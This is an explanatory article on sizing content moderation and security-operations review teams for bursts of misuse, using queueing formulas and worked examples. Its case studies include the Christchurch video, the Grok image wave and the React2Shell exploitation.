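# Sizing content moderation and security teams for bursts of misuse

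## What does it mean to size a review team?

Sizing a review team means deciding how many content moderators or security analysts to have at work, and at what hours, so that cases are decided soon enough at a price the organisation will pay. Moderators check posts that may break an online service's rules, and analysts check warnings of possible break-ins to an organisation's computer systems. In both jobs, cases arrive at times the team doesn't control, a limited number of reviewers decide them one by one, and the cases they can't reach have to wait.

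Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, developed around telephone exchanges and gives fairly exact answers when cases arrive independently. Misuse cases often arrive in bursts, because a newly published software flaw or an attack in the news can prompt many people to attempt misuse at once. A team sized for the average number of cases then falls behind. Explaining why, and calculating by how much, takes a few terms and a couple of formulas.

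### One case in each kind of team

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) describes how a video uploaded to a social media site is typically moderated. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote the report after two years of talks with six services. Software first compares the video with databases of known prohibited material and blocks it if it finds a match. Otherwise the video goes live, usually within seconds. A classifier (a program that estimates how likely an item is to break a rule) may then flag it, or another user may report it. Some services let the classifier remove an item outright when the estimated likelihood is high enough. If the video isn't removed this way, it waits in a queue, often still visible to the public, until a moderator decides whether to take it down. The uploader can usually appeal, which gives someone another case to review.

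*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives an inside account of Facebook's version. Each queue holds similar cases, such as suspected hate speech from one market, and a moderator can clear a case, pass it to a colleague or act on the content. The way Facebook's system opens cases affects the count of arrivals. If two users report the same post at different times, the system opens two cases, and a single report about a page can create separate cases for the posts on it.

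MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) defines a security operations centre (SOC) as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Its cases begin as alerts. Suppose a program on an employee's laptop starts copying files to an unfamiliar server. Monitoring software raises an alert and sends it to a central system that collects alerts and logs. In the workflow described in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), other software then suppresses probable false alarms and ranks the rest. A first-tier analyst searches the logs for evidence and either closes the alert or escalates it to a second tier for a fuller investigation. This first-tier step handles most of the volume, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*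 (2026). Nearly all alerts end up closed. In one large centre whose data Ndichu and colleagues cite, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

Companies that offer AI models run similar queues for accounts and conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag possible preparations for violence in ChatGPT. Trained staff then read the flagged activity in context and ban the account, escalate the case or dismiss it. Banned users can appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts and 398,000 appeals for January to June 2026.

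### Load, utilisation and turnaround

The arrival rate is the number of cases that enter the queue per hour or per day, and the review time is how long a reviewer spends on one case. Multiplying them gives the offered load, which is the average number of reviewers who would be busy if no case ever had to wait. For example, Anthropic's appeals, spread evenly over the 181 days, come to about 92 an hour. If each one took a person 15 minutes (an invented figure), the offered load would be 92 × 0.25, or 23 reviewers, day and night.

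Keeping 23 reviewers on duty at all times would take close to a hundred employees, because covering one position for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people on 40-hour contracts. Reviewers also don't spend all their time at work reviewing cases. Makhijani and colleagues report that productive hours at Facebook often did not match total working hours, and that they had to estimate the difference from signs such as an idle mouse and keyboard.

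Utilisation is the share of reviewing capacity that arriving work uses. A load of 23 on a team of 25 means 92% utilisation. Headroom is the spare capacity as a percentage of the load, so two spare reviewers on a load of 23 give about 9%. If the load exceeds the number of reviewers, the backlog of cases awaiting a decision grows for as long as the excess lasts.

Turnaround time is the time from when a case enters the queue to the decision on it. Cases usually spend most of this time waiting, according to *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). A service target is a commitment about turnaround, such as deciding 95% of cases within 24 hours. TSPA calls turnaround "response time" and distinguishes it from "time to action", which starts when the user uploads the content. A video may do harm for days before anyone reports it, and extra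 reviewers don't shorten that delay.

### Little's law

Under Little's law, the average backlog equals the arrival rate times the average turnaround time (L = λW). If 60 cases arrive an hour and the average turnaround is three hours, the backlog averages 180 cases. If each review takes ten minutes, applying the law to the review step alone gives an average of 60 × 1/6 = 10 cases under review, which equals the offered load. The other 170 are waiting in the queue.

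The proof needs no assumption about how cases arrive. *Little's Law* (2026), a plain-language explanation, represents each case as a horizontal bar that starts when the case arrives and stops at the decision. The lengths of the bars add up to the total time that cases spent in the system. Adding up the backlog over every moment of the period gives the same total, because the backlog at any moment is the number of bars that cross it. Dividing that total by the length of the period gives both the average backlog and the arrival rate times the average turnaround, so the two are equal.

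The equation does not depend on the number of reviewers, the spacing of arrivals or the order in which reviewers take cases. A book chapter, also titled *Little's Law*, recommends it for rough calculations because two of its terms are often easy to estimate and the third can be calculated from them. A manager who can count the backlog and the arrivals can estimate turnaround without timing any cases.

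Little's law relates averages, though. It holds in the long run, or exactly over a period that begins and ends with nothing in the system. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* gives the example of a supermarket that is empty at 7 a.m. and again at 11 p.m. In the middle of a surge, dividing the backlog by the arrival rate underestimates the wait for a case that has just arrived. If reviewers work in order of arrival, that case has to wait while they clear everything ahead of it, which they do more slowly than new cases arrive.

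### Poisson arrivals and the index of dispersion

The number of reviewers needed to reach a given turnaround depends on how unevenly cases arrive, so Little's law alone cannot determine it. The usual starting assumption is that cases arrive independently, as in a Poisson process, where they come at a steady average rate and one arrival does not change the chance of another. This is a natural model for a large population in which each person rarely does anything reportable and nobody coordinates.

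Even when cases arrive independently of one another, the number per hour varies. A queue that averages 100 cases an hour may get 88 in one hour and 109 in the next. For a Poisson process, the variance of the count equals its mean, so the standard deviation here is √100 = 10. The queue will therefore get between 80 and 120 cases in roughly 95% of hours.

The index of dispersion, the variance of the number of arrivals in a period divided by its mean, tests for that property. Independent arrivals give an index of 1, and clustered arrivals give a higher one. Duplicate reports like Facebook's can raise the index. Suppose offending posts appear independently, averaging 20 an hour, and each draws exactly five reports at once. The queue averages 100 cases an hour, but because the number of cases is always five times the number of posts, its variance is 25 × 20 = 500. The index is 500/100 = 5, and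 the standard deviation is about 22, compared with 10 for independent reports. If the five reports are spread over a day, hourly counts will look much closer to Poisson than daily counts do, so an index means little without its period.

### The square-root staffing rule

The Copenhagen Telephone Company was already using a rule for turning load into staff in 1913. van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, give the modern reasoning. Start with an imaginary team so large that no case ever waits. The number of busy reviewers then moves up and down around the offered load. With Poisson arrivals this number follows a Poisson distribution as well, so its standard deviation is the square root of the load. A team exactly as large as the load would be too small about half the time. The remedy is a margin of some multiple, β, of the standard deviation:

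staff = load + β√load

The planner picks β according to how rarely cases should have to wait. At β = 2 the team is two standard deviations larger than the load, and the imaginary team would need more people than that only about 2.3% of the time. A real team does slightly worse, because a queue takes time to clear once it has formed. For large teams the share of cases that wait approaches

1 / (1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β))

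where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. That works out at about 50% for β = 0.5, 22% for β = 1 and just under 3% for β = 2. The waits are short as well. With a load of 100, β = 2 and ten-minute reviews, the cases that wait at all do so for half a minute on average.

| Offered load | Reviewers at β = 2 | Headroom | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
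| 25 | 35 | 40% | 71% |
| 100 | 120 | 20% | 83% |
| 400 | 440 | 10% | 91% |
| 2,500 | 2,600 | 4% | 96% |

When the load quadruples, the margin only doubles, so larger teams need a proportionally smaller margin. van Leeuwaarden and colleagues compare this with two cruder rules. If a planner always adds the same number of spare reviewers, most cases will wait once the load is large. Always adding the same percentage means paying for a lot of idle time.

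The same arithmetic is a reason to merge teams. Four separate teams with a load of 100 each need 480 reviewers in total, while a single merged team needs 440, because no reviewer sits idle while a case waits in another team's queue. Merging only works if every reviewer can take every case. At Facebook, moderators can work only on queues that match their skills, including language, so a platform with thousands of moderators may be closer to a collection of small teams. A language team with a load of 4 needs 8 reviewers under the rule, or 100% headroom.

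The calculation depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that cases arrive independently, which justifies the square root. If they cluster, the margin has to be larger. The second is that the planner knows the average arrival rate, since the load is otherwise a guess.

### How teams plan capacity in practice

Planners mostly start with a volume forecast and an average handling time. TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams* lists what they consider: the expected volume, judged from past volume in a similar area and planned changes such as new detection tools; the average review time; the turnaround the content requires; and whether someone has to be on duty around the clock. These factors also help them decide between employees and outside vendors.

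Besedo's *Why forecasting & scheduling are essential for quality content moderation*, an interview with the head of planning at a moderation contractor, describes the routine in more detail. Her team usually takes 12 to 24 months of a client's past volumes and forecasts the workload by month, within the week and within the day. It then works out how many moderators the agreed service levels require and schedules them. Some of the variation is seasonal (online marketplaces need less moderation in summer and in good weather), and only the client can foresee some of it, such as the effect of a marketing campaign. Neither TSPA nor Besedo gives a formula for the margin above the forecast.

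Security guidance can be simpler still. *Baseline for Security Operations*, from the Western Australian government's security centre (WA SOC), estimates how much outside help an organisation of 50 to 200 staff should buy. It allows 10 hours a month for triage, based on 40 to 60 incidents at about 15 minutes each, but that covers only the low end, since 60 incidents would take 15 hours. For organisations with their own analysts, it recommends starting with two and adding one for every 1,000 to 2,000 staff, a ratio that does not include the arrival rate of incidents.

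Facebook built a simulator instead of relying on a formula. Makhijani and colleagues argue that closed-form formulas do not fit their system, partly because arrival and review rates change over time and arrivals do not match capacity. The simulator replays past cases against the reviewers' real schedules and skills, so planners can test a change before making it or see the effect of adding a batch of cases to a queue. In one example, moving a queue to moderators in Texas raises the work there from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, against 1,660 hours of reviewer time. Utilisation rises from 96.4% to 99.6%, and average turnaround rises from 189 seconds to 1,343. A planner who compared only total hours would have approved the move, because the work still fitted within the reviewers' time.

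Regulators have also started to address spare capacity. The British *Draft illegal content codes of practice for user to user services*, from December 2024, recommend that large services and services with several kinds of risk set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation. When deciding what resources they need to meet those targets, providers should consider how prone the service is to sharp rises in demand after external events. Each provider decides how much extra capacity this requires.

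## Why does a team sized for the average fail in a burst?

A team with enough capacity for its average load can still leave cases waiting for hours, partly because waits rise steeply as utilisation nears 100%, even if the arrival rate never changes. A burst makes waits much longer because cases arrive faster than the team can decide them, and afterwards the team has only its spare capacity to clear the backlog.

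### Waits near full utilisation

In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average time a case waits for a single reviewer:

wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (ca² + cs²)/2 × average review time

Utilisation, ρ (rho), is written as a fraction. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals, ca, is their standard deviation divided by their mean, and cs is the same ratio for review times. Poisson arrivals have a ca of 1, and evenly spaced arrivals have a ca of 0. If every review takes equally long, cs is 0.

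Suppose reviews take ten minutes on average and both ratios are 1, which makes the middle term 1. The average wait is then 10 minutes at 50% utilisation, 40 minutes at 80%, 90 minutes at 90% and 16.5 hours at 99%. A table in *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026) gives the average number of cases in such a system as 4 at 80% utilisation and 9 at 90%, so the rise from 80% to 90% adds five cases, more than the rise from zero to 80%.

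The rise is so steep because a reviewer can clear a chance backlog only with spare capacity. A reviewer at 95% utilisation has half as much spare capacity as one at 90%, so the same backlog takes twice as long to clear and another is more likely to start in the meantime.

Clustered arrivals raise the middle term. Kingman's approximation treats the gaps between arrivals as independent of one another, which they aren't when one event sets off many cases. In *Modeling Tradeoffs between Mobility, Cost, and Performance in Edge Computing*, a study of small computing sites, Waseem and Ali-Eldin (2026) note that the variability term can capture this dependence indirectly. A reasonable way to do this is to replace ca² with the index of dispersion over a long period. In the earlier example, where every offending post draws five reports at once, the index was 5, so the middle term becomes (5 + 1)/2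 = 3 and waits are about three times as long at the same utilisation.

Cases wait less with a large team than with a single reviewer, since a case waits only when everyone is busy. With Poisson arrivals and ten-minute reviews, the average wait for a team of 100 is under 15 seconds at 90% utilisation but nearly nine minutes at 99%. Waits still rise steeply for a large team, though the steep rise begins closer to 100% utilisation.

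When Facebook simulated moving a queue to Texas, for example, the work there rose by only 3%, but reviewers' spare time fell from 59 hours to 7 and average turnaround became about seven times as long. The utilisation term in Kingman's approximation, ρ/(1 − ρ), grows about ninefold, so the approximation gets the size of the effect roughly right. The agreement may be partly luck, because the move also changed the mix of cases, and Makhijani and colleagues warn that their published plots show only the direction of effects.

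### A four-hour burst

Once arrivals exceed capacity, ρ is greater than 1 and Kingman's approximation no longer applies. The arithmetic gets easier, because the excess is so large that random variation hardly matters. A planner can treat arrivals and decisions as steady flows and subtract decisions from arrivals. Queueing theorists call this a fluid model.

Suppose a team can decide 1,000 cases an hour and usually receives 900. An attack in the news raises arrivals to 4,500 an hour for four hours before they return to 900. During the burst, the backlog grows by 3,500 cases an hour and reaches 14,000. Afterwards, the team reduces it by only 100 cases an hour, so clearing it takes 140 hours, or nearly six days. If the team could decide 1,200 cases an hour, the backlog would reach 13,200 and clear in 44 hours.

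In general, let λ be the usual arrival rate, k the factor by which the burst multiplies it, D the length of the burst and c the team's capacity. The backlog at the end of the burst is D(kλ − c). The surplus available to clear it is c − λ. Dividing the first by the second gives the recovery time:

recovery time = D(kλ − c)/(c − λ)

The formula applies when capacity is between the usual rate and the burst rate and the team starts without a backlog. With the first set of numbers, it gives 4 × (4,500 − 1,000)/(1,000 − 900) = 140 hours.

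| Capacity per hour | Headroom over usual load | Peak backlog | Recovery time | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 14,000 | 140 hours | 14 hours |
| 1,100 | 22% | 13,600 | 68 hours | 12.4 hours |
| 1,200 | 33% | 13,200 | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1,800 | 100% | 10,800 | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| 4,500 | 400% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A little extra capacity shortens the recovery far more than it lowers the peak backlog. Raising capacity from 1,000 to 1,200 cases an hour cuts the peak by only 6%, because the burst exceeds the original capacity by 3,500 cases an hour. Halving the peak would take a capacity of 2,750. But once the burst ends, the extra 200 triples the spare capacity available to clear the backlog.

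The longest wait in the table is that of the last case to arrive in the burst, if reviewers work in order of arrival. It equals the peak backlog divided by capacity. Most of the cases that wait are ordinary ones that arrive during the recovery. At a capacity of 1,000, the burst brings 18,000 cases, and another 126,000 ordinary ones queue behind them. All the waits add up to about 1,008,000 hours. At a capacity of 1,200, the total is about 317,000 hours, 69% less, mainly because far fewer ordinary cases have to wait.

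A team with no spare capacity never clears a backlog. InfoQ's *The Mathematics of Backlogs*, a guide for engineers who run software queues, describes a system of 25 programs that together process exactly as many messages as arrive. A faulty update stops 15 of them for ten minutes, and 3.6 million messages pile up. After the repair, all 25 programs work normally, but the backlog stays at 3.6 million. With 30 programs, it would clear in half an hour. For a review team, the equivalent of the faulty update would be a day when many reviewers are ill.

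Recovery times calculated this way tend to be too short. Old messages often take longer to process, according to InfoQ, and people or programs that get no answer try again. In one case, an eight-minute outage left 200,000 messages waiting, and retries then pushed arrivals to 2.5 times the usual rate, so the queue kept growing for another 40 minutes. Duplicate reports probably have a similar effect in content moderation, because a post that stays up longer can draw more of them.

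Small errors of this kind matter most when a team has little spare capacity. Suppose duplicates add 90 cases an hour during the recovery. For the team with a capacity of 1,000, the surplus falls from 100 to 10, and recovery takes 1,400 hours, about eight weeks, instead of 140. The team with a capacity of 1,200 needs 63 hours instead of 44.

The fluid model also slightly underestimates the wait. Waseem and Ali-Eldin compared it with simulations in which a smooth daily-style peak briefly exceeded capacity. In one comparison, its estimate was 14% too low for a small system and 9% too low for one with 16 times the traffic. *Finite-Time Behavior of Erlang-C Model* (2025), a mathematical study of queues with many servers, supports the model's general form. After a sudden shock, the recovery time is roughly the initial queue divided by a rate, apart from constant factors.

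### The same burst every week

If the burst comes once a week, the team receives 4 × 4,500 + 164 × 900 = 165,600 cases a week, an average of 986 an hour. It can handle 1,000 an hour, or 168,000 a week. Average utilisation is 98.6%, so a planner who compares the weekly totals will conclude that the team has enough capacity.

The work only just fits within the week. The backlog builds for 4 hours and takes another 140 to clear, so it lasts for 144 of the week's 168 hours. The average case waits about six hours. If the same number of cases arrived as a Poisson process and each took ten minutes, the average wait would be about three minutes with the same team size and utilisation. A manager who sees only utilisation can't tell these situations apart.

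The team also has very little room for error. If the burst lasted five hours instead of four, the weekly total would be 169,200 cases, which is 1,200 more than the team can decide, so the backlog would grow every week and never clear. If the team could decide 1,200 cases an hour, the four-hour burst would create a backlog lasting 48 hours a week, and the average wait would be just under two hours.

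Even gentle swings in the arrival rate can lengthen waits. Waseem and Ali-Eldin cite a proof that, for a single server, arrivals at a varying rate wait at least as long on average as arrivals at a steady rate with the same mean. In numerical experiments they also cite, the expected delay more than doubled when the rate swung a third above and below its mean, and was over ten times as long when the rate swung between zero and twice the mean. Slow swings lengthen delays more than fast ones because the queue has time to build up, and a four-hour burst is slow for a team whose reviews take minutes.

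### When separate queues surge together

Under the square-root rule, the saving from merging teams depends on their queues being busy at different times, but a common trigger makes them busy at the same time.

Suppose N streams of cases each have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two of them is r. The variance of their total is the sum of the separate variances, Nσ², plus rσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Taking the square root gives the combined standard deviation:

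σ√(N(1 + (N − 1)r))

For 25 streams that each have a standard deviation of σ, the combined load has a standard deviation of 5σ if the streams are independent, 14.3σ if the correlation r between each pair is 0.3, and 25σ if they all rise and fall in perfect step (r = 1). Separate teams would hold margins in proportion to 25σ in total. Merging the teams therefore cuts the total margin by 80% if the streams are independent, by 43% if r = 0.3, and not at all if r = 1.

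Suppose a company monitors 25 client organisations for break-ins, each with an offered load of 100 analysts and a standard deviation of 10. With a separate team for each client and a margin of two standard deviations per team, the company would need 3,000 analysts.

| Correlation between clients | Combined standard deviation | Analysts in a merged team | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2,600 | 4% |
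| 0.1 | 92 | 2,684 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 143 | 2,786 | 11% |
| 1 | 250 | 3,000 | 20% |

As more clients sign up, the share of the margin saved by merging their streams grows more slowly. For a large number of streams N, the combined standard deviation approaches Nσ√r, so merging can save at most 1 − √r of the margin, or 45% at a correlation of r = 0.3.

This is an old problem in inventory research, where a central warehouse can hold less spare stock than many local ones combined. In *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, Eppen (1979) assumed normally distributed demand and expressed the cost of serving combined demand in terms of the mean and variance at each location and the correlations between locations. *A Generalization of the Inventory Pooling Effect to Nonnormal Dependent Demand* extends the result to broad classes of other distributions and confirms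 that pooling is worth more when demands are less positively dependent. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) addresses the problem for staffing, where correlation between uncertain arrival rates also affects how many people each group needs.

The table above probably makes the security company's position look better than it is, because it holds each client's standard deviation at the Poisson value. When attackers start using a newly published flaw in common software, alerts rise at many clients at once, which raises the correlation, and each client's alerts also rise far beyond their usual variation. A correlation estimated from a year of mostly quiet days may reflect almost none of this. Planners have to measure how bursty real misuse is, and the formula shows why they need to measure streams together as well as individually.

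### Harm that comes early

Measuring delay in hours of waiting counts each hour as equally harmful. That is reasonable for an appeal against a ban, where every extra hour keeps someone off a service. It works poorly for a post that spreads quickly, because most of the people who will ever see it may do so within the first day.

Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, tracked public Facebook posts from news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They used a model to predict how much engagement (such as likes, shares and comments) each removed post would have collected, and estimated that removals prevented only 24–30% of the predicted total. Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025) reports that the median post among the 2.6 million in the data took three hours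 to collect half its engagement. Most of the removed posts were some kind of spam, so the figures may not apply to rarer and more serious violations.

The same scale applies to the weekly team's burst. Suppose posts enter the queue when they are published, and their remaining engagement halves every three hours (a simplification, as real engagement tails off more slowly). At a capacity of 1,000 cases an hour, posts that arrive during the burst collect on average 70% of their engagement before a reviewer reaches them. At 1,200 cases an hour, they collect 64%. The extra capacity helps posts that arrive after the burst far more. It shortens the period in which a new post waits more than three hours from 113 hours to 35.

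Late removals can achieve little in a crisis, as happened on Facebook after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) studied Facebook posts by American news sources around the attack. In the weeks before it, removed posts had been up for a median of 21 hours, and removal prevented about 21% of their predicted engagement. Six days after the attack, Facebook began removing older posts, 1,416 of them in the data, which prevented less than 1% of their predicted engagement. Facebook had changed its rules in the meantime, so a backlog may not have caused the delay, but an equally long delay caused by a backlog would have had the same effect on the posts' audience.

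Estimates of the harm from a day's delay differ a good deal. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated the spread of illegal posts through a network of about 10,000 accounts. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it eliminated 95–100% of the illegal content and of users' exposure to it. When removal took one day on average, it cut exposure by about 60%, much more than the 21% measured on Facebook. One likely reason for the difference is that a one-day average in the simulation includes many posts removed within a few hours. The paper also reports that average delays on five real platforms ranged from 6 to 286 days, and concludes that much of this time passes before anyone detects the content.

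Posts that provoke further posts are a partial exception. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled discussions on Twitter, where a post draws half of its direct responses within about 24 minutes. Removal after 24 hours still avoided an estimated 29% of the harmful follow-on posts in a climate-denial discussion, compared with 13% in a less contagious nationalist one. The benefit multiplies because each response that removal prevents would have drawn responses of its own. Their estimate assumes that moderators also remove every harmful response within the same 24 hours, which a team with a large backlog can't do.

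Break-ins leave even less time. Attackers usually gain access to one computer and then move to others, and each move gives defenders more to investigate and repair. In 2025, criminal groups took an average of 29 minutes to make the first such move, and 27 seconds in the fastest case, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) gives a similar average of 34 minutes. If the cases in the four-hour burst were security alerts, the wait for a new alert would pass 29 minutes about 8 minutes into the burst. Raising capacity from 1,000 to 1,200 alerts an hour would delay that point by roughly two minutes.

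## How bursty is misuse in practice?

Misuse is much burstier than a Poisson process, though how bursty it looks depends on what people count. One attacker can make thousands of attempts, which may raise hundreds of alerts. Analysts may handle those alerts as one case, which may turn out to involve no break-in. Most public figures cover attempts or alerts, because software can tally them. Figures for the cases that reach reviewers are much rarer.

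### Intrusion alerts at a US university

*Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (Gurjar and Camp, 2026) analysed about 251 million alerts from 120 sensors on a public university's network between December 6, 2024 and February 2, 2025. The alerts came from Suricata, a program that compares network traffic with known signs of attack. The paper mainly aims to forecast surges, but its per-minute statistics also show how clustered the alerts were. The last column below is the square of the standard deviation divided by the mean.

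| Severity | Mean per minute | Standard deviation | Busiest minute | Index of dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5.64 | 14.26 | 1,225 | 36 |
| Major | 489 | 1,037 | 77,687 | 2,198 |
| Minor | 579 | 951 | 8,119 | 1,565 |
| Informational | 1,307 | 1,123 | 79,876 | 965 |
| Unknown | 2,082 | 1,133 | 42,787 | 617 |
| All | 4,309 | 2,766 | 104,720 | 1,775 |

If critical alerts had arrived as a Poisson process with the same mean, the standard deviation would have been 2.4, and the busiest minute in two months would probably have had fewer than 20 alerts. The actual maximum was 1,225. That minute alone accounts for about 9% of the variance, so an index calculated from two months of data depends a good deal on whether those months include such a minute.

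The indices in the other rows are much larger because those rows count more alerts, not because the alerts were burstier. When the arrival rate itself varies, the index is 1 plus the mean count times the square of the rate's relative standard deviation, so the same relative variation gives a busier stream a higher index. Critical alerts varied the most relative to their mean, with a standard deviation 2.5 times the mean, compared with 0.64 times for all alerts together.

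The paper's category totals add up to about 368 million alerts, not the 251 million it reports, and it gives the collection period as two months in one place and three in another. Dividing each total by its mean rate gives the time it covers, which is about 58 days for critical alerts but only about 40 for all alerts. Only the 58 days fit the collection dates, so the critical-alert figures are probably sound and the overall total probably leaves something out.

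Gurjar and Camp also tested whether alerts set off further alerts. They compared a Poisson process with a constant rate, one with a changing rate, and a Hawkes process, in which each arrival temporarily raises the chance of more. The Hawkes process fitted best in a 1% sample. In the full data, the effect was much weaker, and the alerts looked more like a Poisson process whose rate changes smoothly and drops at night. The effect was strongest when they counted alerts in windows of one or two minutes, and it faded quickly in longer windows of up to 15 minutes. Clustering that brief adds little to the wait in a queue where each case takes 15 minutes, and slower changes in the rate add more.

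These figures also describe raw alerts, while analysts usually work on alerts grouped into incidents. If every incident set off exactly 36 critical alerts within the same minute, and incidents arrived independently, the index for alerts would be 36. But analysts would see about one incident every six minutes, with an index of 1. Real incidents must vary far more in size, since one minute had 1,225 alerts. Still, an index of 36 for alerts is compatible with almost any degree of clustering in incidents.

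### Self-exciting models of reported attacks

Researchers have fitted Hawkes processes to attacks as well as alerts. In these models, the arrival rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the background rate and the sum runs over all earlier attacks, at times tᵢ. Each attack adds φ to the rate, and this contribution shrinks as time passes. The total area under φ is the branching ratio, m, the average number of further attacks that one attack directly sets off. Those attacks set off others in turn, so one background attack leads to 1/(1 − m) attacks in all, including itself. At m = 0.5 that makes two. At m = 1 or above, the process has no stable average rate.

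*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) cites earlier studies that favour Hawkes models for threats to internet services and for data breaches. In the breach data, Hawkes models were more realistic than Poisson models. But a Hawkes process will fit any clustered data better than a constant-rate Poisson process, even if no attack causes another.

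In *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023) tried to separate the two explanations. They used Hackmageddon, Paolo Passeri's database of publicly reported attacks that he judges significant. It lists 2,528 attacks for 2021, about seven a day. Their model also lets the publication of a software flaw raise the attack rate, and they fitted it with three increasingly broad lists of flaws.

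| Flaws treated as outside triggers | Number in 2021 | Branching ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.61 |
| Those that the attack reports name | 128 | 0.58 |
| Those on a US government list of exploited flaws | 175 | 0.56 |
| All published flaws with a severity score above 5 | 17,829 | 0.36 |

When the model leaves out outside triggers, each attack that arises independently seems to lead to about 1.6 others. The figure falls to 0.6 when the model includes the broadest list of triggers. In that second fit, about 35% of attacks come from the constant background, newly published flaws directly set off 29%, and earlier attacks set off 36%. In a simulation where the true branching ratio (the average number of events each event directly sets off) was 0.71, leaving out the triggers produced an estimate of 1.04, which would have suggested a runaway process.

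The fall to 0.36 may overstate the role of published flaws. The broadest list adds about 49 flaws a day, and in the fitted model roughly 24 of them produce one extra attack. Organisations publish most flaws on working days, so the apparent effect of such a dense list may partly reflect the working week. The timing is also uncertain because the database gives only the date of each attack, while the fitted effect of one attack on the next has an average delay of about 13 hours.

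The branching ratio, m, is hard to estimate even with exact times. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) shows that a finite record can describe the short-term behaviour of a process well and still leave m poorly determined, because m also includes effects that arrive very late. A changing background rate also biases the estimate. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) estimates m from counts per window and adjusts for variation that the economic cycle might cause. In its simplest form, that method gives m = 1 − 1/√(index of dispersion). For the university's critical alerts, the result is 0.83, even though Gurjar and Camp found that self-excitation faded within minutes. A planner who has only counts shouldn't read much into a branching ratio calculated from them.

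### How four bursts unfolded

On March 15, 2019, a gunman broadcast his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. The broadcast lasted 17 minutes, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended, according to Facebook's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019). In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the video at upload and removed about 300,000 more after users had posted them, an average of over 1,000 a minute in total. YouTube's chief product officer said in an interview that YouTube received about one upload a second at times in the first few hours (KETR, 2019).

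It is hard to tell how much work this made for moderators. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) explains that Facebook stored a digital fingerprint of the original video so that software could remove similar copies. But people filmed their screens and re-uploaded edited versions to avoid detection, which produced more than 800 visually distinct variants. The burst required about 800 decisions if moderators had to identify each variant once, or 300,000 if they had to decide on every copy that got past the software.

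Removals continued for months after the burst, but at a much lower rate. By September 30, Facebook had taken down 4.5 million pieces of content about the attack, including more than copies of the video, according to RNZ's *Facebook reports removing millions of Christchurch mosque shooting posts* (2019). If that total also includes blocked uploads, the first day accounted for at least a third of the removals over six and a half months, and later days averaged about 15,000 items, or 1% of the first day's number.

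The peak lasted longer in the wave of sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X could publicly ask Grok to alter a photo, and the bot posted the result. The Independent dates the editing feature to December 29, 2025. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. From then until January 8, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. A chart in the syndicated version, *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, shows a peak of nearly 600,000 a day.

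Those totals include harmless images. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women, or about 8,300 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, estimated just over three million, or about 11,400 an hour, but its count also included men and children and started two days earlier. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that a researcher who examined a single day found 6,700 an hour. Indicator reported that the detection company Copyleaks saw only about one a minute on December 31. That was right at the start, and Copyleaks counted only images it judged non-consensual in the part of the stream it observed. All these figures count images posted, and the number of complaints that reached X's moderators could be very different.

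X restricted image creation to paying users on January 8 or 9 (accounts differ) and tightened the rules again the following week. The share of sampled Grok images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10% by January 13–14, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Because X's restrictions cut the wave short, its length doesn't show how long such a burst would last without intervention.

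Attacks on newly published flaws can take longer to peak. On December 3, 2025, the developers of React, widely used software for building websites, disclosed a flaw that let anyone run commands on a vulnerable server with a single web request. By the afternoon of December 11, the internet company Cloudflare had recorded 582 million requests that matched its rules for detecting attacks on the flaw, according to its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. The busiest hour had 12.7 million matches, compared with a reported hourly average of 3.5 million. Dividing the total by that average gives about 167 hours, not the full 209, so the average may leave out hours with few or no matches.

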